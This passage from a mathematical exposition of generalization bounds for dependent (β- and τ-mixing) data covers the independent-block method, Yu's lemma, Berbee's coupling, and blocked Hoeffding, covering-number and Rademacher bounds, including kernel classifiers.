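To bound τ(k) for the coin-driven process, run a second copy from an independent uniform start with the same tosses. Every step halves the distance between the copies, and two independent uniform numbers differ by 1/3 on average, so τ(k) ≤ $2^{-k}/3$. More generally, Comte and colleagues show that if one step with shared noise multiplies the expected distance between any two starting points by at most κ < 1, then τ(k) ≤ $2\,\mathbb E|X_0|\,\kappa^k$, whatever the distribution of the noise. *Functional moderate deviations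 for triangular arrays and applications* (2008) records that τ(k) ≤ $4b\,\alpha(k)$ for real-valued observations bounded by $b$ in absolute value, so α-mixing implies τ-mixing for such observations. *Tail behavior of dependent V-statistics and its applications* (2019) extends the implication to unbounded variables under mild moment conditions.

Learning theorists now use τ-mixing too. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) assumes it to analyse deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the long-term value of actions from its own stored experience. The paper's error bounds converge more slowly than those for independent data. τ suits this regression setting because it controls functions that change gradually. A classifier's 0–1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so a small τ bounds its expectation only with a further assumption, such as that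 few observations fall close to the boundary.

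## Replacing dependent data with independent blocks

The independent-block method cuts a dependent sample into blocks, skips every other block, and treats the remaining ones as independent. This increases the failure probability of the final guarantee by an amount bounded in terms of the β-mixing coefficient. Observations within a block keep their original dependence, so the method only needs dependence to fade across the gaps between blocks.

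### Cutting the sample

Choose a block length $a$ and suppose that $n = 2a\mu$. (If $n$ is not a multiple of $2a$, drop the last few observations.) Consecutive stretches of length $a$ then give $2\mu$ blocks. Write $U_i$ for the $i$-th odd-numbered block and $V_i$ for the $i$-th even-numbered one:

$$U_i = (Z_{2(i-1)a+1}, \dots, Z_{(2i-1)a}), \qquad V_i = (Z_{(2i-1)a+1}, \dots, Z_{2ia}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, \mu .$$

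With $n = 12$ and $a = 2$, for example, the odd blocks hold observations 1–2, 5–6 and 9–10, and the even blocks hold the others. (The indices printed by Mohri and Rostamizadeh leave out the factor $a$.)

Adjacent blocks are only one step apart, and β(1) is usually large. Consecutive odd blocks have an even block of length $a$ between them, so each starts $a + 1$ steps after the previous one ends, and the dependence between them is at most β(a + 1) ≤ β(a). The same bound holds for the even blocks, which are separated by odd blocks. The argument treats the odd and even blocks in turn, so it uses all the observations.

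Let $\tilde U_1, \dots, \tilde U_\mu$ be independent blocks, where each $\tilde U_i$ has the same distribution as $U_i$. Like the ghost sample in the i.i.d. proof, these blocks exist only in the argument. The theory of independent observations applies to them directly, with each block treated as a single observation.

### Yu's lemma

The link between the real and the imagined blocks is a lemma from Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*. For any measurable function $h$ of $\mu$ blocks with values between 0 and $M$,

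$$\big| \mathbb E\, h(U_1, \dots, U_\mu) - \mathbb E\, h(\tilde U_1, \dots, \tilde U_\mu) \big| \le (\mu - 1)\, M\, \beta(a) .$$

The function can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, it can be the indicator of an event, which equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. In that case $M = 1$ and the lemma compares two probabilities.

The proof uses the fact about total variation from the previous section, that replacing a distribution $P$ with $Q$ changes the expectation of $h$ by at most $M\|P - Q\|_{TV}$. To see why, write the expectation as an integral of tail probabilities,

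$$\mathbb E_P[h] = \int_0^M P(h > s)\, ds ,$$

and do the same for $Q$. At each $s$ the two integrands differ by at most the total variation distance, and the interval of integration has length $M$.

Now replace the real blocks with independent ones, one at a time, starting from the last. Let $E_j$ be the expectation of $h$ when the first $j$ blocks have their real joint distribution and the other $\mu - j$ are independent copies. Then $E_\mu$ is the expectation for the real blocks. $E_1$ is the expectation for the independent ones, because a single real block has the same distribution as its copy. The difference between the two is

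$$E_\mu - E_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{\mu-1} (E_{j+1} - E_j) .$$

Each term of this sum replaces only block $j + 1$. The blocks after it are already independent of everything else, so averaging over them leaves a function of the first $j + 1$ blocks, still with values between 0 and $M$. With the first $j$ blocks fixed, we replace the conditional distribution of block $j + 1$ with its marginal distribution. By the fact about total variation, this changes the expectation of the function by at most $M$ times the distance between the two distributions. That distance, averaged over the first $j$ blocks, is at most $\beta(a)$ because β is defined as an average over pasts. Each of the $\mu - 1$ replacements therefore changes the expectation by at most $M\beta(a)$.

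Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, write out this proof in full and correct the constant for functions $h$ that can be negative. The constant should be the length of $h$'s range, which is $2M$ if $h$ takes values between $-M$ and $M$. Their counterexample uses the copy process with two blocks, where all labels equal one fair toss, +1 or −1, and $h$ is 1 if all the labels agree and −1 otherwise. The real blocks always agree, so the expectation of $h$ is 1. Independent blocks agree half the time, so the expectation is 0. The difference is 1, but $(\mu-1)M\beta(a)$ is only 1/2. The version of the lemma in Mohri and Rostamizadeh's *Stability Bounds for Non-i.i.d. Processes* allows any $h$ with absolute value at most $M$, so it also needs the extra factor of 2. Bounds on probabilities are unaffected, since an indicator is never negative.

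### Is the factor μ − 1 necessary?

For some processes, the lemma is close to exact. Suppose each observation repeats the previous one with probability $q$ and is otherwise a fresh uniform draw from the interval between 0 and 1. Then β(k) = $q^k$, the probability that no fresh draw occurs in $k$ steps. Two independent blocks never share a value, but two consecutive odd blocks share one whenever no fresh draw occurs between them. The total variation distance between the real odd blocks and the independent ones is therefore

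$$1 - \big(1 - \beta(a+1)\big)^{\mu - 1} .$$

With β(a + 1) = 0.001 and $\mu = 100$, this is 0.094. The lemma, with β(a + 1) in place of β(a), gives 0.099.

For the symmetric two-state chain, the same two numbers give a distance of only about 0.008. After each gap, the next block is slightly more likely to start in the state where the last one ended. This is a small bias in a coin toss, which takes many tosses to detect, so the distance grows like $\sqrt{\mu - 1}$ instead of $\mu - 1$. The lemma has to cover both processes because β alone does not distinguish between them.

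### Berbee's coupling

A second route to the lemma constructs the independent blocks alongside the real ones, so that the two usually coincide. It uses a result that Henry Berbee published in 1979. *Improved High-Probability Bounds for the Temporal Difference Learning Algorithm via Exponential Stability* (2023) gives a precise version. Let $X$ and $Y$ be random variables with values in Borel spaces, a class that covers all the usual kinds of data, and suppose that a uniform random number independent of both is available. Then there is a variable $Y^*$ that has the same distribution as $Y$, is independent of $X$, and satisfies

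$$\Pr(Y^* \ne Y) = \beta(X, Y) ,$$

where β(X, Y) is the β coefficient with $X$ as the past and $Y$ as the future.

To carry out the construction for the two-state chain with λ = 0.9, let $X$ be the current state and $Y$ the state 10 steps later, which equals $X$ with probability 0.674. If $Y$ differs from $X$, set $Y^* = Y$. If they are equal, use the extra random number to set $Y^*$ to the other state with probability 0.259 and to $Y$ otherwise. Then $Y^*$ equals $X$ with probability 1/2 whichever state $X$ is in, so it is independent of $X$. $Y^*$ differs from $Y$ with probability 0.674 × 0.259 ≈ 0.174, which is β(10) for this chain.

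Barrera and Gobet (2021), in *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples*, extend the result to a whole sequence by working backwards. They first construct a copy of the last block that is independent of all the earlier blocks. Next, they construct a copy of the block before it that is independent both of the blocks before that one and of the copy already made. Requiring independence from the existing copy costs nothing extra, because that copy carries no information about the earlier blocks. Continuing to the start gives independent blocks $U_1^*, \dots, U_\mu^*$, each of which differs from its real counterpart with probability at most β(a). The first block can serve as its own copy, so

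$$\Pr\big( U_i^* \ne U_i \text{ for some } i \big) \le (\mu - 1)\,\beta(a) .$$

Yu's lemma follows because a function $h$ with $0 \le h \le M$ takes the same value on the real and the coupled blocks unless some pair of blocks differs, and then the two values differ by at most $M$.

For the probability of a single event, coupling gives the same bound as the block-by-block proof, but it also compares the averages themselves on the same run of data. When all the blocks coincide, every function has the same average over the real blocks as over the coupled ones, even if the function is unbounded. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) states this for all functions in a class and all weights on the observations at once. It includes both halves of the sample, so the probability that this equality fails is at most $2\mu\beta(a)$. *Simultaneous Change-Point Inference for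 High-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2026) uses the same coupling to locate sudden changes in a series.

Coupling also helps when a few blocks differ. For a function with values between 0 and $M$, each differing block changes the average over the odd blocks by at most $M/\mu$, and the expected number of differing blocks is at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$. So the expected change in the average is less than $M\beta(a)$, which doesn't grow with $\mu$. Suppose $\beta(a) = 0.001$, $\mu = 1{,}000$ and $M = 1$. The bound on the probability that some block differs is 0.999, which is too weak to be useful. But by Markov's inequality, the probability that the average changes by 0.05 or more is at most 0.001/0.05, or 2%. Allowing a small change in the average can therefore give a useful guarantee when requiring every block to coincide would not, although $\beta(a)$ must still be small compared with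 the permitted failure probability.

### A concentration inequality for one predictor

Let $f$ be the loss of one predictor fixed in advance, with values between 0 and $M$. Write $\hat R_{\text{odd}}$ and $\hat R_{\text{even}}$ for its average loss over the odd and the even blocks. The empirical risk is the mean of the two, so it can fall short of the risk by $\varepsilon$ or more only if at least one of them does. By stationarity the two have the same distribution, and adding their probabilities gives

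$$\Pr\big( R - \hat R_n \ge \varepsilon \big) \le 2 \Pr\big( R - \hat R_{\text{odd}} \ge \varepsilon \big) .$$

This step requires no assumption about how the two halves depend on each other, so it holds even when an odd block and the even block next to it are strongly dependent.

Yu's lemma, applied to the indicator of the event on the right, replaces the real odd blocks with independent ones and adds $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ to the probability. The average loss within each independent block is a number between 0 and $M$, and these $\mu$ averages are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, which is McDiarmid's inequality applied to a mean, bounds the probability that their mean falls short of $R$ by $\varepsilon$ or more by $\exp(-2\mu\varepsilon^2/M^2)$. Altogether,

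$$\Pr\big( R - \hat R_n \ge \varepsilon \big) \le 2 \exp\Big( \frac{-2\mu\varepsilon^2}{M^2} \Big) + 2(\mu - 1)\,\beta(a) .$$

For errors in both directions, the factor in front of the exponential becomes 4. The mixing term stays the same because the two-sided event $|R - \hat R_{\text{odd}}| \ge \varepsilon$ still has only one indicator per half. The one-sided inequality is the single-function case of a result that Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove for function classes.

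We can also solve for the margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat R_n + M \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - 2(\mu-1)\,\beta(a) ,$$

provided that δ′ is positive. Compared with the i.i.d. bound for one predictor, the number of blocks $\mu$ has replaced the number of observations $n$, and the mixing term uses up part of the failure probability. If it uses up all of δ, there is no guarantee at any margin. This happens for the copied coin, where β(a) = 1/2 at every gap, so the mixing term is $\mu - 1$ and is at least 1 as soon as each half has two blocks.

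### Long blocks or many blocks

A longer block makes $\beta(a)$ smaller but leaves fewer blocks, since $\mu = n/(2a)$. The best choice is roughly the shortest block that keeps the mixing term well below $\delta$. For instance, we can require $2\mu\beta(a) \le \delta/2$, or equivalently $n\beta(a)/a \le \delta/2$.

When mixing is geometric, with β(k) ≤ $Ce^{-ck}$, it is enough to take

$$a \ge \frac1c \ln \frac{2Cn}{\delta} .$$

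The block length then grows only logarithmically with the sample, and $\mu$ grows almost as fast as $n$. When mixing is algebraic, with β(k) ≤ $Ck^{-r}$, the requirement becomes

$$a \ge \Big( \frac{2Cn}{\delta} \Big)^{1/(r+1)} ,$$

so $\mu$ grows like $n^{r/(r+1)}$. With $r = 1$, quadrupling the data only doubles the number of blocks.

The same exponent appears in a more elaborate theorem from *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2024), which bounds the error of neural networks fitted to time series. Under algebraic mixing, the bound's rate is, up to logarithmic factors, the i.i.d. rate for a sample of size $n^{1-\eta}$, where $\eta$ must be at least $1/(r+1)$. The bound's failure probability contains the term $n^{1-\eta(1+r)}$, which comes from setting the block length $a$ to $n^\eta$ in $n\beta(a)/a$.

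Applying Hoeffding's inequality to block averages gives a looser bound than necessary. The inequality uses only the range of each average, which is the same for a block of 100 independent observations as for a block that repeats one observation 100 times. When the data are independent, the exponent in the blocked inequality is therefore $2a$ times smaller than in the ordinary one. The factor 2 comes from splitting the sample into halves, and the factor $a$ comes from ignoring the averaging within blocks. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, point out that Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance of a block, can avoid the factor $a$ when the deviations are not too large.

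Blocks and gaps can also have different lengths. *Fourier analysis of serial dependence measures* (2017) alternates large blocks with small ones, a scheme it takes from Arcones and Yu. The small blocks need only be long enough to make the large ones nearly independent. If the small blocks are a vanishing share of the data, leaving them out barely changes the sum, which is useful for proving a central limit theorem. This does not help with Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the number of blocks, not their length.

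### Keeping every a-th observation

A simpler way to weaken dependence is to keep only the observations $Z_1, Z_{1+a}, Z_{1+2a}, \dots$ and discard the rest. This leaves $n/a = 2\mu$ observations, each $a$ steps from the next. The proof of Yu's lemma applies with single observations as blocks, and for the average $\hat R_{\text{thin}}$ over the thinned sample it gives

$$\Pr\big( R - \hat R_{\text{thin}} \ge \varepsilon \big) \le \exp\Big( \frac{-4\mu\varepsilon^2}{M^2} \Big) + (2\mu - 1)\,\beta(a) .$$

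The exponent is twice as large as in the blocked inequality, and the mixing term is larger by only one β(a). So discarding most of the data gives a better guarantee, even though it usually gives a worse estimate. For the two-state chain with λ = 0.9, $n$ = 10,000 and $a$ = 100, the full average has an effective sample size of about 526, compared with about 100 for the thinned average. But the blocked Hoeffding inequality treats the full average as a mean of only 50 independent values.

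Thinning can also cover the full average. There are $a$ possible starting points, and together the $a$ thinned samples use every observation once. Barrera and Gobet bound the probability for the whole sample by adding up the probabilities for all of them, which here gives

$$\Pr\big( R - \hat R_n \ge \varepsilon \big) \le a \exp\Big( \frac{-4\mu\varepsilon^2}{M^2} \Big) + (n - a)\,\beta(a) .$$

The mixing term is now about $a$ times as large as with blocks. Under geometric mixing, a slightly larger $a$ offsets this. Under algebraic mixing with $C = 1$ and $r \le 1$, however, $n a^{-r}$ is at least 1 for every spacing $a$ up to $n$, so this argument gives no guarantee, while the block argument still does.

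In return, thinned samples are easier to use because, after the replacement, each one consists of independent single observations, and a published i.i.d. theorem applies directly. With blocks, the theorem has to be reworked for functions of $a$ dependent observations. Kuznetsov and Mohri recommend thinning for processes that only approach stationarity over time, such as a Markov chain started from a fixed state. They compare the thinned sample with independent draws from the limiting distribution, using a version of β that measures the distance to that limit.

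### From Bernstein to Yu

The method began as a tool for central limit theorems. Kuznetsov and Mohri credit the division into blocks to Sergei Bernstein, who extended the central limit theorem to sums of dependent quantities in 1927. Volkonskii and Rozanov's 1959 paper on absolute regularity gave the method a suitable measure of dependence. Kuznetsov and Mohri also name that paper as one of two sources for Yu's proof. Berbee's coupling dates from 1979.

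The other source is Eberlein's *Weak convergence of partial sums of absolutely regular sequences* (1984), which uses what its abstract calls "a simple lemma on the total variation norm" to extend limit theorems for independent variables to β-mixing sequences. According to a review of the paper, the resulting central limit theorem requires a finite absolute moment of some order above 2. The lower the order, the faster the sequence must mix. With finite third moments, β(k) must decay slightly faster than $k^{-3}$.

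Yu extended the comparison to whole classes of functions and proved uniform rates of convergence for them. A review of Yu's paper traces one of its lemmas to a 1983 lemma of Herold Dehling and mentions a five-page appendix on measurability. Measurability matters here because the supremum over an uncountable class need not be a random variable. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (2024) credits its version of the block argument to a 1988 paper by Levental, to Yu, and to Arcones and Yu. Learning theorists generally cite Yu, whose lemma allows $h$ to be the indicator of the event that some predictor in a class has a large deviation.

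## Bounds over a whole class of predictors

The blocked inequality of the previous section holds for one predictor fixed in advance, but a learner chooses its predictor after looking at the data. A finite class takes only one more step. Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains $N$ loss functions with values between 0 and $M$. Apply Yu's lemma to the indicator of a single event, that at least one of these functions has an average over the odd blocks that is ε or more below its risk. Once the blocks are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability for each function, and adding up the $N$ probabilities gives

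$$\Pr\Big( \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \big( R(f) - \hat R_n(f) \big) \ge \varepsilon \Big) \le 2N \exp\Big( \frac{-2\mu\varepsilon^2}{M^2} \Big) + 2(\mu-1)\,\beta(a) .$$

The size of the class, $N$, multiplies only the exponential term. This depends on the order of the steps, because summing the finished inequality over the predictors would multiply the mixing term by $N$ as well. With $N$ = 10,000, μ = 100 and β(a) = 0.000001, that would raise the mixing term from about 0.0002 to about 2.

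### Covering numbers for blocks

For an infinite class, a finite cover can stand in for the $N$ functions. After blocking, however, each observation is a whole block $U$, and a function $f$ acts on it through its average over the block, $f_a(U)$. So we have to cover the class of block averages instead of $\mathcal F$ itself. Meir (2000), in *Nonparametric Time Series Prediction Through Adaptive Model Selection*, shows that this costs only a factor of 2 in the radius of the cover, because the odd blocks contain half of the observations:

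$$\frac1\mu \sum_{i=1}^\mu \big| f_a(U_i) - g_a(U_i) \big| \le \frac2n \sum_{t=1}^n \big| f(Z_t) - g(Z_t) \big| .$$

Covering numbers depend on the points at which we compare the functions, but the standard bounds hold for every set of points, dependent or not. One such bound uses the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of points to which we can assign thresholds, one per point, so that functions in the class produce every pattern of values above and below the thresholds. For functions between 0 and $M$ with pseudo-dimension $D$, the covering number at radius $u$ is at most $e(D+1)(2eM/u)^D$, so its logarithm grows only like $D \ln(1/u)$ as $u$ shrinks.

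Meir's theorem concerns forecasts of $X_t$ from the $d$ values before it, where all values and forecasts lie between $-B$ and $B$ and the loss is the $p$-th power of the absolute error. Let $\hat f$ belong to the predictor with the smallest empirical risk and $f^*$ to the best predictor in the class. Then

$$\Pr\big( R(\hat f) - R(f^*) > \varepsilon \big) \le 8\, \mathbb E[\mathcal N] \exp\Big( \frac{-\mu\varepsilon^2}{512\,(2B)^{2p}} \Big) + 2\mu\,\beta(a-d) ,$$

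where $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the predictors at radius $\varepsilon / (64p(2B)^{p-1})$. The published version has 128 in place of 512. The excess risk of $\hat f$ is at most twice the largest deviation over the class, so the proof replaces ε with ε/2. It makes this change in the covering radius but not in the exponent, where it contributes a factor of 4.

The mixing term contains β(a − d) because each observation is now a window of $d + 1$ consecutive values, and windows that start $a$ steps apart are separated by only $a - d$ steps. With blocks of length 50 and a memory of 20 values, the relevant coefficient is β(30). A longer memory can still help, since the process may depend on its distant past. Meir therefore divides a forecaster's error beyond the unavoidable part into errors due to finite data, the limited class, and the limited memory. Meir uses the bound as a penalty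 to choose both the memory and the complexity of the class from the data, which is called structural risk minimization. This requires knowing the mixing exponent, and Meir has no useful bound on the error from limited memory.

For geometric mixing, Meir chooses blocks of length proportional to $\sqrt n$ and obtains an expected excess risk of order $(\ln n/n)^{1/4}$. The rate is slow because of this block length, which minimizes the failure probability. Blocks of length proportional to $\ln n$ can make the mixing term smaller than $n^{-1/2}$. With these blocks, μ is proportional to $n/\ln n$, and the same inequality gives a rate of $\ln n/\sqrt n$.

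### A faster rate under slow mixing

Logarithmic block lengths are too short when mixing is algebraic. Suppose β(k) ≤ $k^{-r}$, and take

$$a = n^{1/(1+s)}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac12\, n^{s/(1+s)} .$$

The mixing term μβ(a) is then of order $n^{(s-r)/(1+s)}$, which tends to 0 exactly when $s < r$. Hoeffding's inequality for μ blocks gives a margin of order $1/\sqrt\mu$, or $n^{-s/(2(1+s))}$. Yu proved that the largest deviation over a VC class is of order $n^{-s/(1+s)}$, an exponent twice as large. Katsouris (2022), in *Reading Group*, gives the exact range as $0 < s < r$ with $r \le 1$, and the same block lengths. At $s = 1/2$ and a million observations, Hoeffding's rate is 0.1 and Yu's is 0.01, ignoring constants.

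Bernstein's inequality explains the difference. The mean of μ independent variables with variance $v$ and range $M$ typically deviates from its expectation by about

$$\sqrt{\frac v\mu} + \frac M\mu .$$

Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest possible variance, $M^2/4$, but a block average varies much less if dependence fades within the block. The covariance between losses $k$ steps apart is at most $M^2\beta(k)$, since knowing the past shifts the expected value of the later loss by at most $M\beta(k)$ on average. Adding up the covariances within a block gives

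$$v \le \frac{M^2}{a} \Big( 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{a-1} \beta(k) \Big) .$$

For $r < 1$ the sum grows like $a^{1-r}$, so $v$ is of order $M^2a^{-r}$. Because $r > s$, this is smaller than $M^2a^{-s}$, which equals $M^2/(2\mu)$ for the chosen block length. Hence $\sqrt{v/\mu}$ is at most of order $M/\mu$, and the whole deviation is of order $1/\mu$ instead of $1/\sqrt\mu$. Covering a VC class adds logarithmic factors, which can be absorbed by making $s$ slightly larger while keeping it below $r$.

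As $s$ approaches 1, the exponent $s/(1+s)$ approaches 1/2, the i.i.d. value. For $r > 1$ the sum of the β coefficients converges, so $v$ is of order $1/a$, as it would be for independent observations. In this range, *Central limit theorems for empirical and U-processes of stationary mixing sequences* (Arcones and Yu, 1994) proves a central limit theorem that holds uniformly over bounded VC classes, so the largest deviation is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Meir used blocks for $r > 1$ too, because he wanted bounds for a given sample size and a central limit theorem describes the limit of large samples.

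Some classes have infinite VC dimension. For these, Yu's theorem, as Katsouris presents it, requires the logarithm of the covering number, computed on the sample, to grow more slowly than $n^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha < r/(1+r)$. Since the number of blocks μ can grow almost as fast as $n^{r/(1+r)}$, this condition means that μ can be much larger than the logarithm of the covering number. The largest deviation then tends to 0, even for unbounded functions, if a single function with a finite mean bounds them all.

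### Do PAC learners stay PAC?

A PAC guarantee can also apply to a learning algorithm that does not minimize empirical risk. Vidyasagar proved that an algorithm that is PAC for i.i.d. data remains PAC for β-mixing data under what Mohri and Rostamizadeh call "some sub-additivity conditions". Roughly, these conditions bound the algorithm's error on a whole sample in terms of its errors on thinned parts of the sample.

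A contrived algorithm shows why some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the algorithm learns well unless its sample contains two identical inputs, when it returns a useless predictor. Independent uniform inputs never coincide, so the algorithm is PAC for them. Now let each input repeat the previous one with probability 0.1 and otherwise be drawn independently. This process is geometrically mixing, with β(k) = $0.1^k$, but a sample of 1,000 inputs almost certainly contains a repeat, and the algorithm fails. If we keep only every tenth input, repeats almost disappear and the algorithm succeeds on each thinned part. Small errors on the parts therefore do not guarantee a small error on the whole sample.

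Empirical risk minimization avoids this problem when the class has uniform convergence, meaning that the largest deviation tends to 0 in probability. The empirical risk over the whole sample is the average of the empirical risks over its thinned parts, so the largest deviation for the whole sample is at most the average of those for the parts. *Rates of uniform convergence of empirical means with mixing processes* (2003), by Karandikar and Vidyasagar, contains the corresponding theorem for functions with values between 0 and 1 and a family of stationary processes whose β coefficients all lie below one sequence that decreases to 0. If uniform convergence holds for i.i.d. data with the same marginal distributions, at a speed common to the whole family, it also holds for the dependent processes. Nobel and Dembo proved an earlier result of this type in 1993.

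The theorem requires no particular rate of mixing. For any fixed number of blocks, the term 2μβ(a) tends to 0 as the sample grows, because the blocks get longer. We can therefore let μ grow to infinity slowly enough that the mixing term still vanishes. The resulting convergence may be extremely slow, but Karandikar and Vidyasagar derive explicit bounds on its speed. Beta-mixing is sufficient for such a transfer but not necessary. According to the online notebook *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*, necessary and sufficient conditions still seem to be unknown.

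### Deriving the Rademacher bound

VC dimensions and worst-case covering numbers do not depend on the distribution of the data. In 2008, Mohri and Rostamizadeh published the first bounds for dependent data that use Rademacher complexity instead. Their proof follows the i.i.d. proof from the first section, with blocks in place of observations.

As before, let $\Phi = \sup_f (R(f) - \hat R_n(f))$, and let $\Phi_{\text{odd}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{even}}$ be the same quantity computed from each half of the blocks. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so

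$$\Phi \le \tfrac12 \big( \Phi_{\text{odd}} + \Phi_{\text{even}} \big) .$$

From here the argument is the same as for one predictor. Write $\tilde\Phi$ for the version computed from the independent blocks $\tilde U_1, \dots, \tilde U_\mu$. By Yu's lemma,

$$\Pr(\Phi > \varepsilon) \le 2\Pr(\tilde\Phi > \varepsilon) + 2(\mu-1)\,\beta(a) .$$

McDiarmid's inequality now applies, because $\tilde\Phi$ is a function of μ independent arguments. Replacing one block changes the average loss by at most $M/\mu$, however many observations the block contains. The sum of the squared changes is $M^2/\mu$, so

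$$\Pr\big( \tilde\Phi - \mathbb E\tilde\Phi > s \big) \le \exp\Big( \frac{-2\mu s^2}{M^2} \Big) .$$

(Mohri and Rostamizadeh require only that the functions be bounded by $M$. As with Yu's lemma, functions with values between $-M$ and $M$ need $2M$ in place of $M$.)

It remains to bound the mean of $\tilde\Phi$ by symmetrization. The ghost sample consists of μ further independent blocks $\tilde U'_1, \dots, \tilde U'_\mu$ with the same distribution. Exchanging $\tilde U_i$ with $\tilde U'_i$ moves an entire stretch of history from one sample to the other. The dependence inside the stretch stays intact, and nothing outside the stretch depends on it, so the exchange leaves the joint distribution unchanged. This was not true for single observations of a time series. With one random sign per block, the usual argument gives

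$$\mathbb E\tilde\Phi \le 2\, \mathbb E\Big[ \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1\mu \sum_{i=1}^\mu \sigma_i f_a(\tilde U_i) \Big] .$$

The right-hand side is the complexity of the block averages, and we want the complexity of $\mathcal F$. Write $\tilde Z_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th observation in block $i$ and expand each block average. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[ \sup_f \frac1a \sum_{j=1}^a \frac1\mu \sum_{i=1}^\mu \sigma_i f(\tilde Z_{i,j}) \Big] \le \frac1a \sum_{j=1}^a \mathbb E\Big[ \sup_f \frac1\mu \sum_{i=1}^\mu \sigma_i f(\tilde Z_{i,j}) \Big] = \mathfrak R_\mu(\mathcal F) .$$

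The last equality holds because, for a fixed position $j$, the observations $\tilde Z_{1,j}, \dots, \tilde Z_{\mu,j}$ come from different independent blocks and all have the marginal distribution. They are therefore $\mu$ i.i.d. observations, so each position gives the same complexity.

Setting the total failure probability equal to δ and solving for the margin gives the theorem. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

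$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + 2\,\mathfrak R_\mu(\mathcal F) + M \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - 2(\mu-1)\,\beta(a) ,$$

provided that δ′ is positive. Mohri and Rostamizadeh include the factor 2 in their definition of the complexity, so their theorem has a single complexity on μ points where this version has $2\,\mathfrak R_\mu$. Their definition also takes the absolute value of the sum inside the supremum, which can only make the complexity larger.

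For a class of VC dimension $d$, the complexity term is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/\mu}$. Both terms of the bound therefore scale as they would for $\mu$ independent observations. If the observations are independent, the mean of $\tilde\Phi$ is of order $\sqrt{d/(a\mu)}$, so the proof overestimates it by a factor of about $\sqrt a$. McDiarmid's inequality has the same weakness as Hoeffding's. For $r \le 1$ the theorem therefore gives the slower of the two rates discussed above, but its constants are explicit.

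### Estimating the complexity from the sample

To make the complexity term computable, Mohri and Rostamizadeh keep one observation from each block of one half, for example the first, which leaves μ observations spaced $2a$ steps apart. Let $\hat{\mathfrak R}_\mu(\mathcal F)$ be the empirical complexity of these observations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

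$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + 2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_\mu(\mathcal F) + 3M \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta')}{2\mu}}, \qquad \delta' = \delta - 4(\mu-1)\,\beta(a) .$$

The proof applies the previous theorem with failure probability δ/2 and uses the other δ/2 for the estimate of the complexity. Yu's lemma, with single observations as blocks, replaces the retained observations with independent ones. Changing one of these changes $2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_\mu$ by at most $2M/\mu$, twice the bound for changing one block in $\tilde\Phi$, so McDiarmid's inequality adds two more copies of the square-root term. At δ = 0.05, with a negligible mixing term, the last term of the bound becomes about 3.3 times as large. The mixing term doubles, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if β(a) is about half as large as before.

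Rostamizadeh and Mohri, in *Rademacher Bounds for Non-i.i.d. Processes*, leave open whether one can use the entire sample to compute the empirical complexity. It is easy to use half of it, by computing the complexity separately for the first observations of the odd blocks, for the second observations, and so on, and averaging the $a$ results. Changing a block still changes twice this average by at most $2M/\mu$, so the theorem holds with the same constants. The average may fluctuate less than a single estimate, but each complexity in it is still computed on $\mu$ points, so the bound still loses a factor of $\sqrt a$.

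### Kernel classifiers and the exponent r

A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that gives the inner product of two inputs after they are mapped into another space, often one of infinite dimension. Kernel classifiers, such as support vector machines, are linear rules in that space. The sign of a score $h(x)$ gives the predicted label. For a true label $y$ of +1 or −1, the margin is the product $yh(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct.

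Mohri and Rostamizadeh bound the error of all such rules whose weight vector has length at most 1. They replace the 0–1 loss with a loss that equals 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin ρ. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such rule satisfies

$$\Pr\big( yh(x) \le 0 \big) \le \frac1{\rho n} \sum_{t=1}^n \big( \rho - y_t h(x_t) \big)_+ + \frac{4}{\mu\rho} \sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbf K} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta')}{2\mu}} ,$$

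where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with 0, δ′ is as in the empirical bound, and $\mathbf K$ is the matrix of kernel values $K(x_s, x_t)$ for the sample. A larger ρ reduces the complexity term but increases the average shortfall in the first term.

The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries $K(x_t, x_t)$, comes from a short calculation. Let $\phi(x)$ be the image of $x$ under the mapping. The supremum of the inner product of $w$ with a vector, over all $w$ of length at most 1, is the length of that vector, so the empirical complexity of the scores on μ points is

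$$\frac1\mu\, \mathbb E \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^\mu \sigma_i \phi(x_i) \Big\| \le \frac1\mu \sqrt{ \sum_{i=1}^\mu K(x_i, x_i) } .$$

The inequality bounds the mean length by the square root of the mean squared length, in which the products of different signs average to 0. The loss has slope at most $1/\rho$, and a contraction lemma due to Talagrand turns the complexity of the scores into that of the losses at the cost of a factor $2/\rho$. (Without absolute values in the definition of the complexity, the factor is $1/\rho$, and the trace term is half as large.)

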